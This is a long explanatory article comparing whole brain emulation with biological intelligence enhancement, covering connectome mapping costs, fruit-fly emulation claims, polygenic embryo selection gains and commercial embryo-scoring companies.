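# Brain Emulation or Biological Intelligence Enhancement: Which Comes First, and What Each Would Do to the Economy

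## What are the two routes, and what would it mean for one to come first?

Brain emulation and biological intelligence enhancement are two proposed ways to produce minds more capable than today's, and both start with the human brain. Emulation would copy a specific person's brain into a computer. Biological enhancement would make living people more intelligent through genetics, medicine or implants. Neither has yet produced a mind that surpasses the most capable people. Since the 1990s, economists, philosophers and futurists have argued about which will arrive first and how each would affect output, wages and growth. Progress in artificial intelligence has changed that argument, because AI doesn't copy anyone's brain and already does paid work.

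An emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It is also called an upload, a whole brain emulation or an "em". It would start out no cleverer than the original person, and its advantages would come from the computer, which could run it faster, back it up and copy it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of 2014 notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists three technologies needed to build one. Scanning records the brain's fine structure, translation uses software to turn the images into a model, and simulation runs the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. The model has to include the connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them, which differs from person to person. Because the connectome alone can't be run, the model also needs rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how their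 connections change over time, known as a functional model. MIT's McGovern Institute puts the human brain at tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, and reports that many neuroscientists think mapping and understanding all of it is beyond current technology.

Biological enhancement covers a wider range of techniques. Germline methods select or edit embryos, eggs or sperm, so that the change is present from conception. In embryo selection, for example, a clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose one by its polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Adult methods would use drugs, gene therapy, cell transplants or brain implants. A method that adds a few points to a test score falls far short of strong enhancement, which would reliably produce people at least as able as the most able humans so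 far.

Researchers state such gains in IQ points. Test designers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 scores above 145. A modest shift in the average can therefore greatly increase the number of very high scorers. If everyone gained 15 points, about 17 times as many people would score above 145 on the old norms. The scale ranks people against one another and does not measure an amount of intelligence, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. The scores also mean little for a mind far beyond anyone who has taken the test.

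The third route is purpose-built AI, which engineers design and train without copying an individual brain. Every AI product on sale today is of this kind. Human-level AI is purpose-built AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, including scientific research. Purpose-built AI has already arrived before emulation, but emulation could still, in principle, arrive before human-level AI.

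### Where the question came from

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level AI. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was among the hardest engineering tasks. If so, computers with roughly the brain's processing power would exist well before anyone knew how to make them think.

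To copy a brain without understanding how all of it works, neuroscientists would need a good-enough model of each small unit, perhaps a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, that predicts the unit's next state from its current state and inputs. They would then take apart one real brain, record every unit with its state and connections, and rebuild the whole in software. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

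Hanson thought the same ignorance would also hold back biological enhancement. He expected people to surround themselves with electronic aids but keep much the same motives and mental abilities, just as evolution had mostly left the old parts of the brain alone and added new modules around them. Hanson therefore put uploads ahead of both rivals on the single assumption that brains are very hard to understand. From that order, he derived a fast-growing population of copied workers and falling wages.

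Hanson had compared porting a human mind to a computer with writing an artificial one. AI came from a third method, training. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin observed in *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026) that nobody learned to engineer intelligence from first principles. Engineers instead trained systems with large amounts of data and computation, using nearly the same methods that were available in 2000 but at a far larger scale. They got a working product without understanding it in detail, which is the advantage Hanson had seen in uploads.

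Twenty years after Hanson's essay, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included both routes among five paths to a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition (raising human intelligence), brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations (better ways for people to think together). According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a summary of the book, Bostrom considers brain-computer interfaces unlikely to lead to superintelligence and thinks biological enhancement might yield a weak form of it. An implant meant to make a living person more intelligent counts as biological enhancement in the broad sense, although Bostrom lists it separately.

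These paths affect one another. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argues that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so enhancement would bring forward the day when machines overtake them. He favours enhancement anyway, because he thinks more competent people would then oversee the change. Bostrom also expects that, before researchers could copy even a crude human-like mind, their work on emulation would help others build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing it. If that is right, early success on one route would change when the others arrive, so forecasters cannot estimate the dates of emulation, enhancement and AI independently.

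### Three meanings of "first"

Two people can disagree about which route comes first simply because they count different events as a technology's arrival. It could be when somebody first demonstrates the technology, when it becomes worth more than it costs to whoever pays for it, or when so many people use it that the effect shows in national statistics on output, wages or productivity.

The birth of a child whose parents chose the embryo by its polygenic score is a weak demonstration of enhancement, since a score predicts averages and nobody can tell from one child what the choice added. The child will not hold a job for about twenty years, or run a laboratory for perhaps thirty-five. Wide use takes longer still. If, from some year on, a tenth of all parents used the method, their children would make up a tenth of the workforce only after everyone older had retired, some sixty-five years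 later. An adult method, such as a drug, would avoid most of this wait because people who already had jobs could use it.

With emulation, the long gap may come at a different point. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes a "frozen" emulation, which reproduces how neurons fire but not how their connections change. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. It would be a historic demonstration but a very poor worker. It might still be useful in research. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that scientists could manipulate emulations as freely as any computer model while keeping the realism of an actual nervous system.

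Once an emulation could learn a job, copying it would speed up wide use, if there were hardware to run the copies. The memo's author, who used the AI model Claude extensively for the estimates, thinks one emulation would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips. At that rate, all the AI chips the author expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, too few to detect easily in any national statistic, however good they were as workers.

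Purpose-built AI has already gone through the early part of this sequence. By Belkin's account, the learning methods of 2000, when a typical task was classifying grayscale images of digits, are nearly the same as those that now automate report writing, translation and software development. Researchers demonstrated the method about two decades before products could take on much of an office worker's job.

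So which route comes first can depend on how we define "first". Suppose the first child chosen for a high score is born, researchers run the first human emulation fifteen years later, and somebody sells the first emulation worth hiring three years after that. Biological enhancement comes first by fifteen years if a demonstration is enough, but emulation comes first if the result has to be useful, because the child is still in education at eighteen.

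Arrival in the third sense concerns growth rates, which are easier to picture as doubling times. The doubling time is how long an economy or population takes to double at a steady growth rate, roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in ten. One that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. People cannot multiply nearly that fast. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child survived and had as many children, each generation would be four and a half times as large as the last, and with 28 years between generations the population would double about every 13 years. Hanson argues that an upload population could grow as fast as factories made new hardware, because each copy starts as a trained adult.

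### The claim that uploads come last and matter little

The sceptical view of emulation combines two claims, that it will arrive after both biological enhancement and human-level AI, and that it will then do little to output, wages or growth. Either could be true without the other. Emulation could arrive late and still transform the economy if it did something that no earlier technology did as cheaply. If it arrived early but produced only 5,000 very expensive emulations, it would have little economic effect.

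Some authors expect emulation to come after AI and to matter little. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, the essayist Tim Tyler argues that other intelligent machines will come well before emulation is feasible, and that few people will then care to pursue it, much as few now want to build aeroplanes with flapping wings. He adds that the organisations best placed to pay for machine intelligence, such as search companies and hedge funds, want something enormous and superhuman and have little use for a human-sized agent. Belkin argues that AI has already come first and that simulated brains are unlikely ever to be in economic demand, because they carry the "legacy code" of evolution and suit modern tasks about as well as the unaided mind suits long division. The 2026 memo takes the same view on both points, except in cases where somebody needs a specific person and not just the work.

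All three compare emulation with AI. None shows that emulation would also come after biological enhancement, as the word "last" requires, and the memo gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its author estimates that, with help from superintelligent AI, a human emulation would take about six months on a very optimistic view and more realistically over a year. A child conceived on the day such an AI arrived might still be an infant when the first emulation ran. But methods of enhancing adults could speed up too, so even if the memo is right about AI, either emulation or biological enhancement could come first.

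Other authors accept only the claim about order. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that partial progress towards emulation would feed into AI long before a complete emulation existed. Yet it also says a true emulation would be very helpful to humanity, because the emulation could raise its own intelligence and perhaps prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Everything and more*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) considers feasibility and finds emulation at best no more compelling than the other far-flung routes to superintelligence.

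Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, is harder to place. Byrnes doubts that anybody can copy a brain without first understanding how it works, and thinks any period with uploads but without brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most. Yet Byrnes would welcome large numbers of sped-up people who could take their time over making AI safe. This is a claim about safety, and a few hundred emulated researchers could matter a great deal to safety without measurably changing economic output.

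Hanson's 1994 essay challenges both propositions. A more recent challenge is a plan by a researcher who goes by davidad to achieve human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of the plan, the organiser called it "huge if true".

Hanson and the sceptics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Hanson's scenario, the upload era ends when human-level AI becomes available at competitive hardware costs, or when people understand brains well enough to modify them substantially. Tyler and Belkin expect uploads to arrive, if they ever do, in a world where cheaper machines already do the work. They disagree with Hanson about whether uploads will have any period without a cheaper rival, and how long it would last. The economic effect of uploads therefore depends on the price of the nearest substitute at the time, and the order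 of arrival is only a rough guide to that price.

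## How would a human brain be emulated, and how far has the work got?

Every method that can map a brain's individual connections destroys the brain. Technicians pump in chemicals that fix the brain's structure as the animal dies, then remove the brain, cut it up and image the pieces under a microscope. Software traces each neuron from image to image and people correct its mistakes, which produces a map of the connections, called the connectome. Modellers then have to add a model of how the neurons behave and find a computer large enough to run the emulation. Anyone who wanted to become an emulation by this route would have to die before or during the process.

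The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys all of these steps and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It defines an emulation as a model that produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail, and a simulation as a model that only matches the outputs. For instance, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

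The report also sets a minimum standard and grades models on seven features: the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, how far connections can change, the detail inside each neuron, the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave (neuromodulation), and time resolution. A "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts a real brain is measured separately. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, gives a simpler list in Asimov Press: a wiring diagram, the relevant non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. No existing model of any animal has all four.

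### Slicing, swelling and imaging

To follow a neuron's thinnest branches and see where they touch other neurons, a microscope has to resolve details about 20 nanometres across. Light microscopes blur anything finer than about 250 nanometres, so for decades researchers relied on electron microscopes. In one method, a diamond knife cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope images each section. In another, a beam of ions shaves a few nanometres at a time off the face of a block of tissue, and the microscope images each fresh surface. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Allowing for downtime, such a machine records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second.

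Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, at the upper speed, 20 machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume and would take about 190,000 machine-years. They also cite a less favourable estimate of 300,000 machine-years, or 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so buying 30,000 would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. Maintaining them for three to five years would cost about as much again.

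Expansion microscopy overcomes the resolution limit of light microscopes by enlarging brain tissue. Technicians soak thin slices in a gel that swells in water, loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and let the gel expand it evenly in all directions. If they expand it twentyfold, details 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins and see them in the same images. This is useful because the receptors at a synapse help to determine its strength, and electron microscopes can't identify them, since they show shapes but very little chemistry.

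Expansion is currently slow. The most advanced demonstration, a method called LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years, three to five times as many as with electron beams. But LICONN used a standard and fairly cheap microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could match the speed of electron microscopes. The 2026 memo assumes the speed of an existing light-sheet microscope that is 56 times faster than LICONN's but not yet sharp enough to trace neurons. On that assumption, it estimates 16,000 machine-years and about $4 billion for a human brain. The estimate therefore depends on a microscope that nobody has built, and nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain.

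Compression would make storage less of an obstacle. A raw scan of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Existing methods can shrink such images 128-fold while leaving them clear enough to trace neurons, which would reduce the scan to about 16 to 22 exabytes. The largest data centres can each hold several exabytes.

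### Tracing the neurons

An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through about 50,000 images for every millimetre of its length. A single tracing error by the software cuts one neuron in two or fuses two into one, so people check the results, which is called proofreading. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed from an epilepsy patient, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

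Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first one, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, to about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

The estimates for a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, show how much depends on proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the imaging at $200–300 million and the proofreading at $7–21 billion, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. Two years later Schons wrote in Asimov Press that about $100 million and five years would do. Three advances explain the difference:

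- Expansion microscopy lets laboratories use light microscopes in place of scarce electron microscopes.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron show up in its own colour, so that software can match two fragments of a neuron even where it can't follow the fibre between them.
- Google Research's PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool, raised the speed of proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images.

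The second and third matter most, since proofreading made up at least 96% of Wellcome's total. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. Outsourced proofreaders earn about $10 an hour, so the work would cost roughly $75 million, which is in line with Schons's total but leaves little for anything else. This estimate also assumes that the tool works as well across a whole brain as it did on its test images.

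The saving may not fully carry over to people. Researchers use viruses to deliver the barcode genes, and neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying. The best virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. Even if the saving did fully carry over, a human connectome would cost around $120 billion at Schons's price of about $1.40 a neuron, or twice that if cost scales with tissue volume.

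### Why a map is not enough

The part of the functional model that biologists understand fairly well is how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 how the giant nerve fibre of a squid fires, and most detailed models still build on their equations. A much simpler version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs just one:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

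Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The connectome shows which neurons contribute to I, and through how many synapses. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the connectome doesn't give the strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of the neuron. Modellers have to measure these values, guess them or fit them to other data.

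The rules for learning are much harder to find. Synapses strengthen and weaken within minutes, and neurons grow and prune branches over days or weeks. To work out the rules, researchers would need to observe the same synapses before and after they change, but microscopes sharp enough to show a whole brain's synapses require dead tissue, so the images capture only one moment. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field largely can't track such changes reliably. Without these rules, an emulation stays "frozen" and can't learn.

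One approach is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and then preserve and examine them after different intervals. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but the 2026 memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

It is also unclear how exact the rules must be. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 critique, argues that rough models may be good enough, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and real brains evolved in noisier conditions. Another replies that random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a model that gets one signalling pathway wrong makes the same error everywhere, which is how a tiny dose of LSD changes a mind completely. The first commenter answers that LSD also has visible effects on a few neurons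 in a dish, so small tests would catch such a mistake. That seems right for errors that appear quickly, but an error in a learning rule might take weeks to show, and researchers would have to run the tests for that long.

#### The shortage of data

To fill in what the map lacks, modellers compare their model with recordings from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of such data holds models back more fundamentally than a lack of computing power. The most useful data would be a recording and a connectome from the same animal, and these are exceptionally rare. Mapping has also moved well ahead of recording:

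| Animal | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | All of it, about ten times over | About half |
| Fruit fly | All of it | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | Less than a millionth of the brain | Thousands at most |

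Even the good recordings have gaps. Most track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but too slowly to show every spike. They last only minutes or hours, and the animal's head is usually clamped in place. They also show neurons' activity but not what caused it. Researchers can test what causes what by switching chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but they can't do this to single cells in a living human brain.

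Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record the activity of every neuron in a human brain. They plan to work out in small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and proteins predict its behaviour, then apply what they learn to a map of a human brain. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Buying more microscopes could speed up scanning, but no amount of equipment guarantees that structure will predict function well enough.

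#### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on how detailed the model is. One current AI chip could do the calculations for a whole mouse brain, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has only 0.288. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. That is fairly close to the memo's estimate of 20,000 chips with less memory each. The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly, and the links between them could slow the model down more than the arithmetic.

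Researchers have already run models of this size. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 120 times slower than real time. They had no human connectome, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Their work suggests that computers are nearly big enough, but they did not copy a particular brain in the way emulation requires.

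### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Models of the worm in a simulated body now crawl and perform other basic behaviours, but none is a faithful emulation. Mapping a brain is therefore probably not most of the work of emulating it.

Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, an international group of laboratories and volunteers, published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Proofreading the first version took 33 person-years. The same month Philip Shiu and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published a computer model that used the map almost unchanged. They gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire equation with the same parameter values. They set the strength of each connection by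 multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, chosen by trial and error, and made it positive or negative according to whether the first neuron was likely to excite or inhibit the second.

They then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the network. It reached MN9, a motor neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis, as real flies do when they taste sugar. The model also predicted which neurons along the way would trigger feeding if activated directly, and the team checked by activating those neurons in live flies with light, a technique called optogenetics. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that experiments bore out 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test, or 84% without the optogenetic tests.

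That is a remarkable result for a model with one free constant and no learning, but the model covers only two behaviours, feeding and grooming the antennae, and both are short reflexes with fairly direct wiring. In a second model from 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the connections of the fly's visual system to match the connectome and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The trained model predicted the activity of real neurons that had played no part in the training, in agreement with about 25 earlier studies. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that such papers open an entirely new field. Other neuroscientists still dispute how much of a brain's function can be inferred from its structure.

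#### The simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, an American start-up that now employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body and, for the first time, produced several behaviours with it.

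Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints, and ran them in a loop. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions to walk, turn, groom or eat. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

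The simulated body's controllers had already learned movements such as walking by imitating real flies, and the brain model only selected among them. The simulation left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly. Engineers set some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity shown on much of the screen had little effect on behaviour, and the model largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* observes that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video.

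Weeks later Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a convincing gait proves little. In *The digital sphinx* they connected a network built from the worm's connectome to the body of a fly, and trained a small network between the two to reproduce how real flies walk. The combined model walked on six legs with realistic joint movements, although a worm has no legs and fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. The paper's reviewers thought it oversold the quality of existing connectomes and neglected earlier work on worms, but welcomed it as a counterweight to sensational claims.

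Eon's fly adds little to the evidence for emulation that Shiu's tests had already supplied. The 91% figure comes from experiments on living animals that could have come out differently, while the video involved no comparable test. Троицкий вариант reports that the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on the system by mid-October 2026.

#### The male fly

In September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, Google and elsewhere published a larger map, covering the complete central nervous system of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven electron microscopes.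 The map has 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers can trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs, which they could not do with FlyWire.

Within days, hobbyists had used the map to make videos of fly brains playing the games Doom and Beat Saber and trading cryptocurrencies. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most did not run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to the muscles. The author of the Beat Saber fly said that it had overlearned a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible network trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behaviour, or training altered the connections themselves. Given these results and the missing connection strengths, delays and electrical properties,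 no model yet reproduces even the best-mapped animal's behaviour from its own wiring. Mineault still thinks the nerve cord could be a major advance, since modellers no longer have to invent the link between brain and body.

### Fish, mice and human tissue

A fish may be the best animal for solving the shortage of data. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once, and they expect a complete connectome soon. Adult zebrafish are opaque, but adults of another small fish, *Danionella*, have see-through skin and no bone over the top of the brain. Janelia announced in June 2026 that it would raise the number of scientists working on *Danionella* from about 10 to 100 or more, according to TPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). They plan to map every connection in a brain with about three times as many neurons as a fly's, and to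 record all of those neurons firing, eventually while the fish swims freely. Janelia's founding director calls the project "a big, risky bet". If the project succeeds, researchers will be able to test properly whether structure predicts function in an adult vertebrate.

Work on mice is at a much earlier stage. The largest piece mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and proofreaders have completed only about 2% of those neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, 2–3% of the brain. The models are smaller still. One, for example, covers a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. In September 2026, *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reported the most detailed map so far of the mouse's motor cortex. Swiss and American researchers combined 547 experiments to make it and found 16 distinct subregions. The map shows the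 pathways between areas but not individual synapses, so nobody could run it as a model. As of December 2026, no group appears to have published a connectome of a whole mouse brain.

The largest human sample is the cubic millimetre from the epilepsy patient. It contains about 16,000 cells, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of images. The team had fully proofread 104 of the cells when the data was released.

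Eon Systems has named the mouse brain as its next target. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but size may not be the main difficulty. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another, and that their wiring provides much of what a mammal's cortex has to learn. That helps to explain why Shiu's model worked as well as it did with only a map and one constant. In a mouse, and even more in a person, much of what matters comes from experience. The map should still hold traces of that experience in the number and size of the synapses, but modellers would need to know how strong each synapse is to read them. To let the emulation go on learning, they would also need the learning rules, which nobody has yet measured.

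## How could biology raise human intelligence, by how much and how soon?

Companies already sell a weak form of biological enhancement. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and transfers one of the embryos to the womb. Customers can now pay for a prediction of which embryo would grow into the person with the highest IQ, and choosing that embryo adds a few points on average. Anything close to strong enhancement would need techniques that do not yet work in people, such as eggs made from stem cells, hundreds of gene edits in one embryo, or treatments that change an adult brain.

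### Choosing among embryos

Brothers and sisters differ genetically because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. A polygenic score captures part of this difference. Compared with a random choice, parents who pick the highest-scoring embryo can expect:

expected gain = (expected best of n draws) × (spread of the score among siblings)

The expected best of n draws is how many standard deviations the highest of n random values from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The spread is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in IQ across the population. Genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so the variance in predicted IQ among the embryos is about 5% of the population's IQ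 variance. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the spread is √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos should then beat the couple's average by 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 IQ points.

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before, because it is less likely to beat the best so far. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, illustrates this with a polygenic score for education. Choosing from ten embryos gains a child about ten months of schooling, but a couple would need 1,000 embryos to gain another ten months.

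The worked example leaves out another reason why scores predict less well within families. Geneticists build a score by comparing unrelated people, who differ in their homes as well as their genes. Variants that are more common in prosperous families correlate with high test results even if they don't affect the brain. Parents' genes may also influence how they bring up their children. Siblings share their parents and ancestry, so this part of the score can't help anyone choose between them. If the same difference in score predicted an IQ difference only three-quarters as large between siblings as between strangers, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.2 points to 3.9.

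The sceptical essay estimates that the genetic scores for intelligence available when it appeared explained 4.9% of variance, after correction for family effects. Using such a score to choose among ten embryos would gain 3.6 IQ points. The essay estimates that no score of this kind could explain more than 14%, which would yield about 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

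A newer commercial score has almost reached that limit. Aporia, an online magazine, reports that a one standard deviation difference in the score goes with a difference in intelligence of about 0.40 standard deviations between families and 0.36 between siblings. The score therefore keeps most of its predictive power between siblings, which is the comparison that matters when choosing among embryos. Using the sibling figure, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives a gain of 5.9 IQ points (1.54 × 0.71 × 0.36 × 15). The 0.71 is the square root of one half and allows for the smaller spread among siblings.

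How much further embryo selection can improve depends on how much of the variance in intelligence scores common genetic variants can explain. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) uses studies of unrelated people, which suggest a limit of at least 33%. That would allow a gain of 9 points from choosing among ten embryos. A lower estimate of 14% comes from comparing siblings. It is the safer guide to embryo selection because it doesn't confuse the effects of genes with those of the home. Under either estimate, a perfect genetic predictor would add only a few points to what companies can already offer.

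Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle yields four or five, according to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, and many transferred embryos never lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of screening for disease, found that earlier predictions had overstated the benefit by ignoring these failures. They could also greatly reduce the gain in IQ. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with an even chance of becoming a baby, and the clinic transfers them one at a time, highest score first. With the 10% score, the possibility of failure cuts the expected gain from 3.9 points to about 2.2. Branwen modelled two groups of real IVF patients, using the weaker scores of 2016, and got gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

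Even if embryo selection reliably produces an average gain, the result for any one child is hard to predict. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres above average, with a wide range around that figure. They also checked height predictions in 28 families whose children had grown up. Science News reported in *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* that the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five.

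### What the companies offer

In 2021 Genomic Prediction, an American company, announced the first baby chosen by a polygenic score, and a competitor called Orchid entered the market two years later. Both screened only for disease. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay from 2025, describes how two other companies began predicting other traits within weeks of each other. Nucleus used the raw data that Genomic Prediction had given its customers to predict IQ, height and eye colour. Herasight then launched an intelligence score that it said could add 6 to 9 IQ points, with a gain of 6 for a couple who had five embryos. Heliospect, a start-up, had been quietly offering gains of 3 to 7 points since about 2023, according to *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), an essay by the co-founder of a company that researches embryo editing.

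Herasight's figure of six points from five embryos looks high. Even the newer score that Aporia describes would give about 4.4. A reader of Aporia who tried Herasight's online tool got about 7 points from ten embryos, equivalent to about 5 from five. Part of the difference may come from how companies treat measurement error in IQ tests. A company's score predicts underlying ability better than it predicts the result of a single test, so a gain looks larger when stated in terms of underlying ability.

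The companies also dispute one another's numbers. Herasight accused Genomic Prediction of reporting accuracy between families instead of within them, and Orchid of including age in its Alzheimer's predictor, which raises its apparent accuracy but can't help distinguish between embryos. Herasight also called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. People on all sides of the debate cite the geneticist Alex Young on how scores can mislead, and he endorses Herasight's research. The 2025 essay treats his endorsement as good evidence that the product works, though Young had been working with the company and the essay discloses its author's conflict of interest.

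No laboratory has tested the predictions on people whose parents selected them as embryos for IQ, because the oldest such children are still very young. Companies check their scores on adults whose results they already know, and assume that the same variants will have the same effects in an embryo. That assumption seems reasonable for small gains, since an embryo's DNA is the DNA the adult will have.

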